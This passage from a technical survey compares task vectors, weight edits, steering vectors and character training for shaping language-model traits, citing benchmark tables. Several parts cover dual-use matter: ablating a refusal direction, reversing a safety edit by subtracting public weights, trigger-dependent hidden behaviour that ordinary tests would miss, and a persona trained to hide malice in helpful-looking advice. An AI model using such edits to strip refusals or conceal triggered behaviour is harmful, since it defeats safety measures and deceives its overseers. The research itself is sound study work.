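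Vectors can be added or subtracted without interfering with other tasks only if each vector has no effect on inputs outside its own task, so that τᵀ∇f(x) is zero for all of those inputs. This condition is called weight disentanglement, and large pre-trained models already satisfy it to some extent. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, except when the tasks were related, such as two kinds of digit reading. They suspect that this is why so many vectors could be added with little interference.

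Iurada and colleagues try to enforce the condition during training. They rank the weights by how sensitive the model's output is to each one. When they deleted the 10% with the least influence on one task, the model also stayed accurate on the other tasks, so roughly the same weights seem to be unimportant across tasks. Their method fine-tunes only low-influence weights, because they expect changing these to disturb other tasks least. They report that it beats earlier methods at both addition and subtraction.

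### Combining several traits

Character traits are harder to keep apart than image tasks. Sun and colleagues added five personality vectors to the same model at once, in all 32 combinations of high and low. Instruction following got worse when the five coefficients summed to more than 2, so they used at most 0.4 for each vector. They then checked how well the intended level of each trait predicted the measured one. The figures are correlations, averaged over the five traits:

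| Method | Questionnaire | Word choice in a self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 |
| Amplifying or suppressing neurons | 0.429 | 0.209 |
| Adding the five vectors | 0.575 | 0.180 |
| Adding them after random thinning | 0.646 | 0.304 |

The thinning, a technique called DaRE, sets a random half of each vector's entries to zero and doubles the rest, so that fewer of the vectors' changes fall on the same weights. It helped on both measures. The drop in correlation from above 0.9 for single vectors to 0.575 probably overstates the interference, because the single-vector test covered a much wider range of strengths, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

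As measured by the questionnaire, a plain prompt set five traits at once better than any of the weight edits, though the edits beat the neuron method. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, also consider weight changes easier to combine than steering vectors, which is why they translate adapters into vectors.

### Separating a trait from the ability learned with it

Fine-tuning a model on toxic text makes it more toxic, but also changes how it handles grammar and common knowledge, and the vector includes all of these changes. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, try to separate toxicity from the other changes by comparing the toxic vector with vectors from seven unrelated fine-tuned versions of the same model, trained on material such as physics books, Roman novels and instructions. Anything the toxic vector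 has in common with the others is probably not toxicity.

The comparison runs separately for each weight matrix. Let W₁ and W₂ be the changes that two fine-tuning runs made to the same matrix, and let P₁ and P₂ be the projections onto the directions in which each change can alter the layer's output. If a direction belongs to both, applying P₂ and then P₁ leaves it as it was. If it belongs to only one, the two projections shrink it or wipe it out. The eigenvalues of P₁P₂ measure how much of each direction survives, and the researchers count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85. They then split the toxic change into two parts:

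W_shared = P_shared W₁ and W_unique = W₁ − W_shared.

This is the same operation as projecting a direction out of an activation. In the example with toxicity and arithmetic, it would turn (0.6, 0.2) into (0.6, 0), and the developer could then subtract several times the result without harming arithmetic.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with two toxicity benchmarks, making a separate vector for each. The last column averages the scores on four control tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and question answering in several languages.

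| Version of Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

On ToxiGen, plain subtraction barely reduced toxicity and lowered the model's scores on the control tests by several points. The largest drop was in reasoning, from 39.0 to 30.1. Subtracting only the unique part removed far more toxicity and lowered the control scores less. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that ordinary task vectors fail to reduce toxicity effectively, but that is too strong for RealToxicityPrompts, where plain subtraction removed about two thirds of the toxicity.

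The control tests are also more demanding than the one used for GPT-2. That test, perplexity on Wikipedia articles, shows whether a model still writes fluently, but a model can write fluently while reasoning much worse. GPT-2 could therefore have had a similar loss despite the good result in 2022.

The result depends on the collection of other vectors. Stronger subtraction damaged the control scores most when the collection held only two vectors, and least when it held all of them. The choice of vectors could also leave some of a trait such as sycophancy in place. If most chat models flatter users a little, their vectors will share some flattery with the sycophancy vector, and the method would class that shared part as ability and not subtract it.

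### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

A developer can also cancel the shared part by training a second copy for that purpose. The contrastive version of weight arithmetic, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, fine-tunes one copy towards the trait (θ⁺) and another towards its opposite (θ⁻), and uses the difference between them:

θ_new = θ_start + λ(θ⁺ − θ⁻).

Suppose each copy's change consists of a common part c, which comes from training on this kind of material at all, and a trait part t, which has opposite signs in the two copies. Then

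θ⁺ − θ⁻ = (θ_start + c + t) − (θ_start + c − t) = 2t.

The common part might include the topic of the prompts and the format of the answers. As with a steering vector made from average activations, the subtraction doesn't remove systematic differences between the two sets of examples, such as in length. Random differences between the two training runs also remain.

Ilharco and colleagues had already used subtraction to cancel what two vectors share. They wanted a model to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data. They took a vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added a vector for unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one for unlabelled Amazon text. The smallest of their three models scored 89.9%, compared with 88.6% after training on labelled Amazon reviews alone and 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. The gains were smaller on the larger models.

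Few independent studies have tested the contrastive method on behaviour. The most direct test is in *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which compares the method with activation steering on six Llama and Gemma models. *C-ΔΘ* studies refusal rather than a character trait. The goal is for a model to refuse more requests in one harmful category, such as planning crimes, without refusing harmless ones. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply with them. They tested the methods on 500 new harmful prompts per category and 500 harmless ones.

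They also propose a variant that first identifies the parts of the network that matter most for refusal and then edits only those, which make up less than 5% of the weights. The table gives refusal rates for the crime category on two of the six models, with harmful prompts first and harmless ones second. "Conditional steering" adds the vector only when a detector flags the prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
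|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.2% / 1.2% | 34.8% / 0.4% |
| Activation steering | 84.6% / 25.0% | 90.2% / 68.0% |
| Conditional steering | 81.8% / 1.8% | 78.4% / 19.4% |
| Contrastive weight vector | 86.0% / 15.4% | 83.0% / 3.0% |
| Their restricted variant | 83.6% / 2.6% | 90.8% / 2.8% |

(The contrastive vector in the table covers only the output weights of the perceptrons, so that it edits the same type of weights as the variant.)

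Both weight edits were more selective than ordinary steering on both models, by a very wide margin on Gemma. But the comparison favored the weight edits, because Kasliwal and colleagues trained each weight vector on harmful prompts from the relevant category, whereas they built one general steering vector per model from refusals of 100 harmless instructions. Adding a vector that represents refusing harmless instructions will naturally make a model refuse some of them. Conditional steering removed most of this problem on Llama, where it was as selective as the best weight edit. The experiment doesn't show that editing weights is better than steering activations for this change, and each result comes from a single run.

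### How sensitive the result is to λ

Kasliwal and colleagues also tried the full contrastive vector, which covers the attention and perceptron weights in every layer, at several strengths on Gemma-3-4B. For requests for medical advice, raising the strength, λ, from 1.0 to 1.5 increased refusals of harmful prompts from 47.2% to 89.0%, but it also increased refusals of harmless prompts from 4.2% to 40.2%. At λ = 2, the model refused 89.2% of harmless prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts rose sharply over the same range for legal advice and sexual content, but only at higher strengths for crime and hate speech. For hate speech, the model refused only 4.2% of harmless prompts at λ = 2.

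They present these jumps as a reason to prefer their restricted variant, and they report the full vector at λ = 1.5 for every category. But for sexual content, the model refused 83.0% of harmful prompts and 3.6% of harmless ones with the full vector at λ = 1, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% with their variant. Much of the full vector's poor performance on this model therefore comes from using the same coefficient for all five categories.

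The choice of coefficient also makes it hard to tell whether subtracting the second copy cancels anything. When the researchers deployed the copy trained only to refuse, with no subtraction, it refused between 93% and 100% of harmful prompts across all models and categories, but also between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones. On Gemma-3-4B in the crime category, it refused 57.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.2% for the full contrastive vector at λ = 1. The subtraction may not explain this gap, because the two copies differ in their general readiness to refuse, and subtracting one from the other should preserve that difference. The refusal-only edit may instead have been too strong, since the contrastive vector also causes blanket refusal when λ is high enough. Testing this would have required scaling down the refusal-only edit as well.

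They say it is an open question whether their restricted method would work for less obvious behaviours such as sycophancy. A refusal is usually clear from its first few words, but sycophancy can take the form of an omitted criticism, which is harder to train against and to score.

### What lasts, and who can undo it

Once a developer saves the edited weights, the change is permanent. The edited model has the same size and speed as the original, and any software that runs the original can run it. But this doesn't guarantee stable behaviour over a long conversation. Kasliwal and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens per reply, so their results don't show whether the edited models would keep the changed trait after several turns of argument.

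Undoing the edit is simple for anyone who has kept the vector:

θ_start = θ_new − λτ.

If the model has been trained further since the task vector was added, subtracting the vector removes the original change but leaves the effects of the later training, which may have interacted with that change. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can undo ordinary fine-tuning just as easily. The practical advantage of a task vector is that the developer can also undo part of the change, or move the weights in the opposite direction.

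Kasliwal and colleagues point out that anyone with their vector could subtract it to suppress refusal, so they plan to publish the edited models but share the vectors only with people they have vetted. This protects less than it seems to, because the original Llama and Gemma weights are public. Anyone can subtract them from the published models to get the vector, already multiplied by its coefficient. Anyone with the original weights can therefore easily reverse a safety edit to an open model, although an attacker could also just use the original.

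### Moving a task vector to another model

A task vector works only on models with the same architecture, and in practice only on those that descend from the same starting weights. Song and Zheng (2026) give two reasons in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The first is that two models trained from scratch will almost certainly order their hidden units differently. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's behaviour, so a layer with n units has n! equivalent orderings. A vector that adjusts unit 17 in the first model would then adjust a unit with an unrelated role in the second. Fine-tuning mostly keeps the roles that units already have in the starting weights.

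The second reason is distance. Let 𝓛 be the loss, a measure of a model's errors, and let L limit how sharply it curves. For two trained models θ₁ and θ₂, the loss of the averaged model satisfies

𝓛((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) ≤ (𝓛(θ₁) + 𝓛(θ₂))/2 + (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Averaging can add only a little error when the models are close together, as two fine-tuned versions of one model usually are, but the formula allows a large error when they are far apart. This fits Ilharco and colleagues' finding that high learning rates, which tend to move the weights further, harmed combined vectors more than they harmed the individual fine-tuned models.

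Personality vectors seem to transfer between closely related models. Sun and colleagues report that theirs carried over to three kinds of model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one fine-tuned to play characters such as Beethoven, one for Korean and one that interprets images. They added 0.6 times the specialized model's task vector and 1.4 times the personality vector to the original weights, rather than adding the personality vector to the finished specialized model. This strengthens the trait but keeps only part of the change that made the model a specialist, so some of its special skill may be lost.

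A developer who moves to a new base model has to fine-tune again to get a new task vector, but can usually get a new steering vector without training.

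## When a weight change and an activation change have the same effect

A developer can rewrite some activation changes as weight changes that give exactly the same output for every prompt, so the two versions have the same trait strength and side effects. Other pairs match only approximately, and the mismatch depends on how large the change is and how much it has to vary between inputs.

### Folding a projection into the weights

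Removing a direction is an exact case. Let d again be the trait direction, scaled to length 1. The attention part and the perceptron in each layer both end with a matrix W, which turns an internal vector z into an addition Wz to the residual stream. Projecting d out of that addition gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z.

The developer can therefore store

W′ = W − ddᵀW

and skip the projection at run time.

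In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this edit to remove a direction that controls refusal. They applied it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the token embeddings, any position embeddings, and the output matrices of the attention parts and perceptrons. Output biases must be edited the same way. If nothing added to the residual stream has a component along d, the stream has none either, so the edited model behaves exactly like one with d projected out at every layer and token. The edit isn't equivalent to projecting out d at a single layer, which would leave d available to earlier layers.

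Let d = (0.6, 0.8) and let W be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then dᵀW = (3, 2), and the edited matrix W′ = W − d(dᵀW) has rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). For the input z = (2, 1), Wz = (4, 7), which has a component of 8 along d. Subtracting 8d from this activation gives (−0.8, 0.6), which equals W′z. For z = (0, 1), Wz = (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along d, and both the activation change and the weight change give (0.8, −0.6).

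Glass and colleagues also scale the edit, using W − a·ddᵀW, with a between 0 and 1, to weaken a trait and W + a·ddᵀW to strengthen it. Amplification multiplies the existing component along d, so it can't introduce a trait that is absent. When they amplified brevity with a = 1 in every layer, the text degenerated, so they tuned a for each layer separately.

Partially suppressing each addition once is different from partially suppressing the whole stream after every layer, because the second method shrinks early additions repeatedly. With a = 0.5, an addition would keep only about a thousandth of its component after ten layers. Full projection doesn't have this problem, because projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once.

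### Storing a constant offset

Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv to every token, and no edit to W can reproduce that for every input. An edit ΔW adds ΔWz, which doubles when z doubles and is zero when z is zero, whereas αv stays the same. Suppose the developer in the example above wants to add (1.2, 1.6) to every output. A matrix with rows (0, 1.2) and (0, 1.6) does this for the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 1), but only because both have a second coordinate of 1. For the input (4, 2), it adds (2.4, 3.2).

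The offset can be added exactly to a bias, a vector that the model adds regardless of the input, so Wz + b becomes Wz + (b + αv). Because the bias is stored in the model, this also counts as embedded steering. But many models have no bias in the right place. Of the 18 language models that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, 13 have no bias terms and none has one at the output of the perceptron or of the whole layer. The developer of such a model would have to add a bias to the architecture, and software written for the original model might not load the result.

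(The token embeddings are an exception. Each token selects exactly one row of the table, so adding v to every row adds v to every token. But this offset enters before the first layer, whereas trait steering usually targets a middle one.)

Training a bias and training a steering vector on the same data can also give different results. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias inside a layer may pass through a nonlinear step before it reaches the residual stream. The gradient for the bias is then multiplied by the derivative of that step, so training can produce a different vector.

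The threshold methods that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty can't be built into a weight matrix or a bias, because they have to check each token against the threshold at run time.

### A match for small changes

Fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, including ones that sit before a nonlinear step, so no exact formula turns the result into steering. For small changes, a first-order approximation keeps the terms proportional to the change and drops squares and higher powers. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, apply it to the gated perceptron that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

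MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h).

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write a_g for W_g h, a_u for W_u h, and m for φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u, the vector that W_d receives. Steering the perceptron's input by a small Δh changes its output by about

W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)].

Small changes to the three weight matrices change it by about

W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + (ΔW_d)m.

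The bracketed parts have the same form, but steering has no counterpart to (ΔW_d)m. The matrix W_d determines which directions the perceptron can write in, so changing W_d can make the perceptron write in a direction that no change to its input could produce.

Adila and colleagues overstate the match when they conclude that the two changes differ only by that term. The brackets are equal only if a single Δh satisfies both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. Each product usually has more entries than h, so in most cases no exact solution exists.

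The approximation also gets worse as the change grows. Suppose every quantity is a single number, the three weights are 1 and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, so that the perceptron returns h². Raising h from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.41, close to the first-order estimate of 0.40. Raising h from 2 to 3 raises the output by 5, but the estimate is 4. Strong trait steering may therefore be too large a change for the match to hold.

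### Steering after the whole layer

Steering the perceptron's output can supply the missing term, because the developer can add any vector there. Adila and colleagues instead steer after the whole layer, once the perceptron's output has been added to the residual stream. In a small Llama 3.2 model, the perceptron's output was only 40–70% as large as the layer's full output. A steering vector computed from the perceptron's output alone can't vary with the rest of the stream, which includes what the attention part has just added.

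This advantage exists only if the push depends on the input. Adding a fixed vector to the perceptron's output gives the same sum as adding it to the residual stream immediately afterwards.

The push in their experiments does depend on the input:

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h).

In the main comparison, φ leaves its input unchanged, W₁ compresses the activation to 8 numbers, and W₂ expands them again. This adapter was trained at every layer with the model's own weights frozen, then tested on six benchmarks of common sense, mathematics and nested list operations. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for three of the four models tested.

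| Model | LoRA | Adapter after each layer | Fixed vector at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The adapter came close to full fine-tuning with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. But it is a small network that reads each activation before changing it, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well ordinary steering vectors work. The fixed vectors, though also trained, fell further short of full fine-tuning, by 1.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

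### Functions that only one method can express

Steering after a layer changes the sum of the layer's input and the perceptron's output, while editing the perceptron's output matrix changes only the perceptron's output. A simplified layer that returns x + F(x) shows the difference, where F(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The layer returns 4 for x = 2 and −2 for x = −2. In this example, a weight edit can only rescale F(x), and steering can only rescale the whole sum.

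| Desired function | Result for x = 2 | Result for x = −2 | What achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | −2 | A weight edit alone |
| 2x + 2F(x) | 8 | −4 | Steering alone |
| 2x + F(x) | 6 | −4 | Both together |

Steering would have to halve one output and leave the other alone to produce the first function. A weight edit can't produce the second, because F(−2) is 0 and rescaling it still gives 0. Halving F(x) with a weight edit and then doubling the sum with steering produces the third. Developers have more ways around these limits in real models, because they can also change the weights inside F or use other layers.

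This is the case for joint adaptation, which trains a LoRA adapter and an activation adapter together. When Adila and colleagues did this without further constraints, the two adapters learned nearly the same directions and added little to each other. They therefore projected the LoRA adapter's output directions out of the activation adapter:

W₂ ← (I − VVᵀ)W₂,

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the LoRA adapter's output directions. This is the trait-removal projection again, with several directions instead of one.

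The gains were small. The constrained version beat every alternative in three of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 0.6 points, and tied for first in two. On one benchmark it beat a rank-8 LoRA adapter by 3.8 points, but a rank-16 adapter came within 0.1 points of it. The benchmarks all measured accuracy, so they don't show whether joint adaptation would help with a character trait.

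### Turning an adapter into a steering vector

The first-order approximation also gives a recipe for converting a weight change into a steering vector. Kunda and colleagues multiply an adapter by a strength s, so that the weights are W + sΔW, and ask how fast the activations at a given layer change as s increases from zero. For a prompt x,

h′(x, s) = h(x) + s · ∂h′/∂s(x, 0) + error.

The derivative is a direction in activation space, and s acts as the steering coefficient. Because the derivative differs between prompts, they average it over M of them:

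v = (1/M) Σ ∂h′/∂s(x_m, 0).

The conversion introduces two errors. The first comes from curvature and is at most ½s²K for each entry of the activation, where K is the largest magnitude of the second derivative between zero and s. The second comes from averaging. If an adapter moves an activation by 2 units on one prompt and 4 on another, the average vector moves it by 3 on both. Kunda and colleagues show that this error is also bounded by second derivatives, specifically those that measure how the derivative changes with the prompt. They also developed a way to combine adapters while keeping second derivatives small.

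They tested the vectors on three styles: heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language. A classifier checked whether each model showed the requested styles, alone and in combination. At a single layer, their vectors succeeded 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for mean-difference vectors and 30.3% for the best other steering method. The combined adapters reached 79.9%, but they act on every layer. The fairer comparison is with steering at every layer:

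| Model | Steering at one layer | Steering at every layer | Combined adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

On Qwen, fixed vectors reproduced most of the adapters' effect. On the other two models they reproduced half or less, and steering at every layer made the result worse on Mistral. The loss could come from curvature, from averaging over prompts or from both, because the experiment doesn't separate these two errors.

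### How much of a weight change is the same for every input

Steering with a fixed vector adds the same vector for every input, while a weight change adds ΔWz, which depends on the input z. The simplest case is a rank-1 adapter, ΔW = baᵀ. It adds b scaled by aᵀz, so the added vector always lies along b, but its size and sign vary with the input.

Trained adapters could use this freedom a great deal or hardly at all. To measure it, Gröger and colleagues let μ be the average of z over many inputs and split the push in two:

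ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The first part is the same for every input, so it lets a weight matrix imitate a bias, as the shared coordinate did in the numerical example. They trained LoRA adapters on each of their 18 models, then kept or removed this shared part and measured how much of each adapter's gain remained.

| What the adapter learned | Only the shared part | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
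| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits: a set language, persona or format | 88% | 33% |
| Simple rules, such as copying the input | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables | 74% | 26% |

The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because sometimes either part alone is enough. The traits depended heavily on the shared part, but they were simple and did not include sycophancy or malice.

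Gröger and colleagues trained one fixed vector per layer from scratch and got an average accuracy of 0.746 on the 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA adapter and 0.620 for the original models. Fixed vectors did better here than in Adila and colleagues' work, but the two groups used different tasks and training settings. Full fine-tuning scored only 0.718 in Gröger and colleagues' setup, so it was an easier baseline to match.

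The exceptions suggest that a fixed push works best when the model already has the ability. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), vectors trained with rewards came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics, and LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. The difference is clearer in image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), Meral, Oktay and colleagues fitted fixed vectors to six image models that other developers had trained with rewards, and recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain. The vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for adapters that had learned the faces of six invented people, and a LoRA adapter of the same size did better.

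The result also depends on how the researcher finds the vector. For a model trained to render text in images, averaging the activation changes recovered 21.5% of the gain, while fitting vectors to the model's output recovered 94.4%. A poor result from an average vector therefore doesn't prove that the weight change's effect needed to vary with the input.

The correspondence also runs from activations to weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student model was trained on number sequences from a steered model. The training changed the student's weights so that its activations shifted towards the steering vector. The similarity between this shift and the steering vector exceeded 0.5 for every trait with LoRA and 0.3 with full fine-tuning.

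### Predictions for generalization, side effects and hidden behaviour

These results lead to some predictions about traits, which the mathematics alone can't confirm.

A trait should spread widely if every training example shows it, because training can then fit the data by adding nearly the same push to the activations on every input, including prompts unlike the training examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a case consistent with this prediction. After being trained to choose risky options, Gemma 3 12B described itself as risk-seeking, which the training data never mentioned. A LoRA adapter at a single layer was enough to produce this effect, and it pushed activations along almost the same line on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. If the data showed the trait in some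 contexts and its absence in others, training should produce a push that varies more with the input, and the trait should spread less.

Ordinary steering should have more harmful side effects than a well-trained weight change of equal strength, because it adds the steering vector at full strength even when the trait is irrelevant, such as when the model is doing arithmetic. The effect of a weight change, ΔWz, can be close to zero on such inputs, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this.

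The shared push can also have side effects. Training one image model on human preferences cut its colour variation to 55% of the original level and the variety among images for the same prompt to 52%. Meral and colleagues' fixed vectors cut them to 54% and 52%. They had fitted the vectors to the trained model's output, so some resemblance was likely, but the result shows that moving a change from the weights to the activations doesn't necessarily remove its side effects.

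A weight change should be able to hide a trait more easily than a fixed vector added to the activations. In a rank-1 adapter, aᵀz could be large when the prompt contains a particular phrase and close to zero otherwise, so ordinary tests would miss the trait. A fixed vector is always present, so its effect should show up on ordinary prompts.

Adding the same vector regardless of the prompt can still make a model's behavior depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options when it didn't. They added the vector to the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present, and the model chose correctly on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind. The model failed a further test of whether it would report having a trigger, but so did a model with a LoRA adapter.

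Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to. For example, if a prompt has ten tokens that receive equal attention and the vector raises the trigger token's score by 3, the trigger's share rises from 10% to e³/(e³ + 9), or 69%, because attention is proportional to the exponential of the score. In a prompt without the trigger, the vector has nothing to amplify. When they restored the original attention queries (the vectors that determine what a token attends to) at the last token, the trigger stopped working.

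A developer therefore can't rule out hidden behaviour just because an intervention is a single fixed vector. The risk seems greatest for vectors trained on data that contain a trigger, as this one was. A vector made by averaging activations with and without a trait isn't trained this way, so the original prediction may hold better for it.

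## Training a trait into a model on purpose

Character training uses fine-tuning to give a chat model a lasting personality. In *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book, Lambert lists prompting, activation steering and training in order of increasing effect and effort. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-wrote, is one of the few studies that compare all three directly.

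### A constitution, a teacher and self-description

The method begins with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing a character. The humorous constitution, for example, includes being willing to tease users gently and joke about one's own mistakes. Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas, most of them defined by style, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Others are more relevant to safety. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, the "loving" one is gentle and supportive, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The researchers trained each persona into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

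The first training stage is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, has the constitution in its system prompt and answers in character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the teacher's answer y⁺ more likely relative to the student's own answer y⁻, by minimizing

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

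Here π₀ is the student's probability for an answer before training, π is its current probability, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training multiplies the probability of the teacher's answer by e¹⁰ and divides that of the student's answer by e¹⁰, the bracket equals 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. For a 200-token answer, a factor of e¹⁰ makes each token only about 5% more likely on average. Two extra terms in the loss keep training stable and reward the teacher's answers directly.

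*A list of research directions in character training* points out that DPO works less well on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The post instead suggests a method in which the student writes the answers itself and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives each token.

In the second stage, introspection, the distilled model writes about itself with the constitution in its context. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, writing, for example, a letter to an earlier version of itself or a Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune the model on all 12,000 texts, with the constitution removed. The texts add details that the constitution lacks. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Both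 stages train LoRA adapters.

To find out what else had changed, the researchers offered each model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge model guessed the choice from the reply, and the researchers used 25,000 such choices to give every trait a chess-style rating. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also became less inclined to choose traits opposed to their persona, although the constitutions describe only the desired ones. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. Some of the effect comes from the scoring, because one trait's rating can rise only if others fall.

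### Telling the model to drop its role

Maiya and colleagues expected that a trait learned more deeply than role-play would become the model's normal behaviour. To test this, they gave each model 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions to leave the role, such as a request to ignore role-play and answer naturally. A small language model, used as a classifier, then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each response. They scored the predictions with F1, which is lower when the classifier misses a persona or names one wrongly. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.09.

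Character training had the highest average score, ahead of distillation alone. Models with a persona in the system prompt often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering was much more robust than prompting on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. So on Llama and Gemma, the comparison supports a clear advantage for character training over prompting and a smaller, less certain one over steering.

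The test is hard for system prompts by design, because the user's instruction contradicts the system prompt and the model has to disobey one of them. A steering vector or a weight change contains no instruction for the user to contradict. Some of the eight user instructions tell the model to respond in the way that feels most like itself, which a model trained to be sarcastic can obey by being sarcastic. Others ask for a neutral tone, and the sarcastic model scores well on those only by ignoring a reasonable request. A developer would want a trained trait to persist despite such instructions if the trait were honesty, but probably not if it were sarcasm.

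The steering baseline could also have been stronger. The researchers compared answers to a single prompt, "please talk about anything", with and without the constitution. They took the main direction in which the answers differed and used it to steer about three quarters of the layers. They set the strengths by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They count this tuning as a drawback of steering, which is fair, since the same training recipe worked on all three models. But it's unclear whether steering failed on Qwen because of the model itself or because the vector or strength was poorly chosen. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, describes Qwen's built-in personality as more rigid and harder to train away than Llama's or Gemma's. In *Steer Like the LLM*, however, ordinary mean-difference vectors worked better on Qwen2.5-7B than on either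 Llama model, which suggests that Qwen isn't especially resistant to steering.

The researchers also didn't match the methods on trait strength before the challenge. The classifier learned from ordinary responses by all four methods, so it could recognise each persona in each form, but recognisable personas can still differ in strength. If training produced a stronger persona than steering did, more of it would remain after the instruction to drop the role, even if it went no deeper. Lambert writes that the classifier method needs more investment, but that it was the best available without established tests.

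A second test put the model in a conversation that had already started out of character. The original model answered the first prompt, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. These are the F1 scores for that reply:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

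Introspection clearly helped the persona withstand a contrary example in the context. It also added about 8 million training tokens, and the researchers didn't test further distillation on the same number of tokens, so the gain may come partly from more training of any kind. The test supports adding this second training stage, but it didn't include steering or system prompts, so it doesn't show whether training persists better than steering.

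The persona weakens considerably outside chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reuses the published models and classifiers for ten of the personas. On ordinary chat prompts, the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. The same models then worked as agents, with a long system prompt and software tools, until they sent an email. On the emails, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. These were still well above the scores for the original models, which were close to chance, and above the 0.18 to 0.26 for models trained with distillation alone.

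Some of the drop may come from the classifier, which was trained only on chat responses. A commenter on the post suggested that the models may suppress their character in emails, which would make sense when they write on a user's behalf. Still, if character training had replaced the model's default persona everywhere, the trained character should have shown more in free-form prose. A fixed steering vector might carry over better to other kinds of text, but the post includes no test of one.

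### Coherence and general ability

The researchers also had a judge model compare pairs of responses to the same 500 prompts and pick the more coherent one, given the persona. They kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. The table shows how often the judge picked the fully trained model's response.

| Opponent | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
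|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

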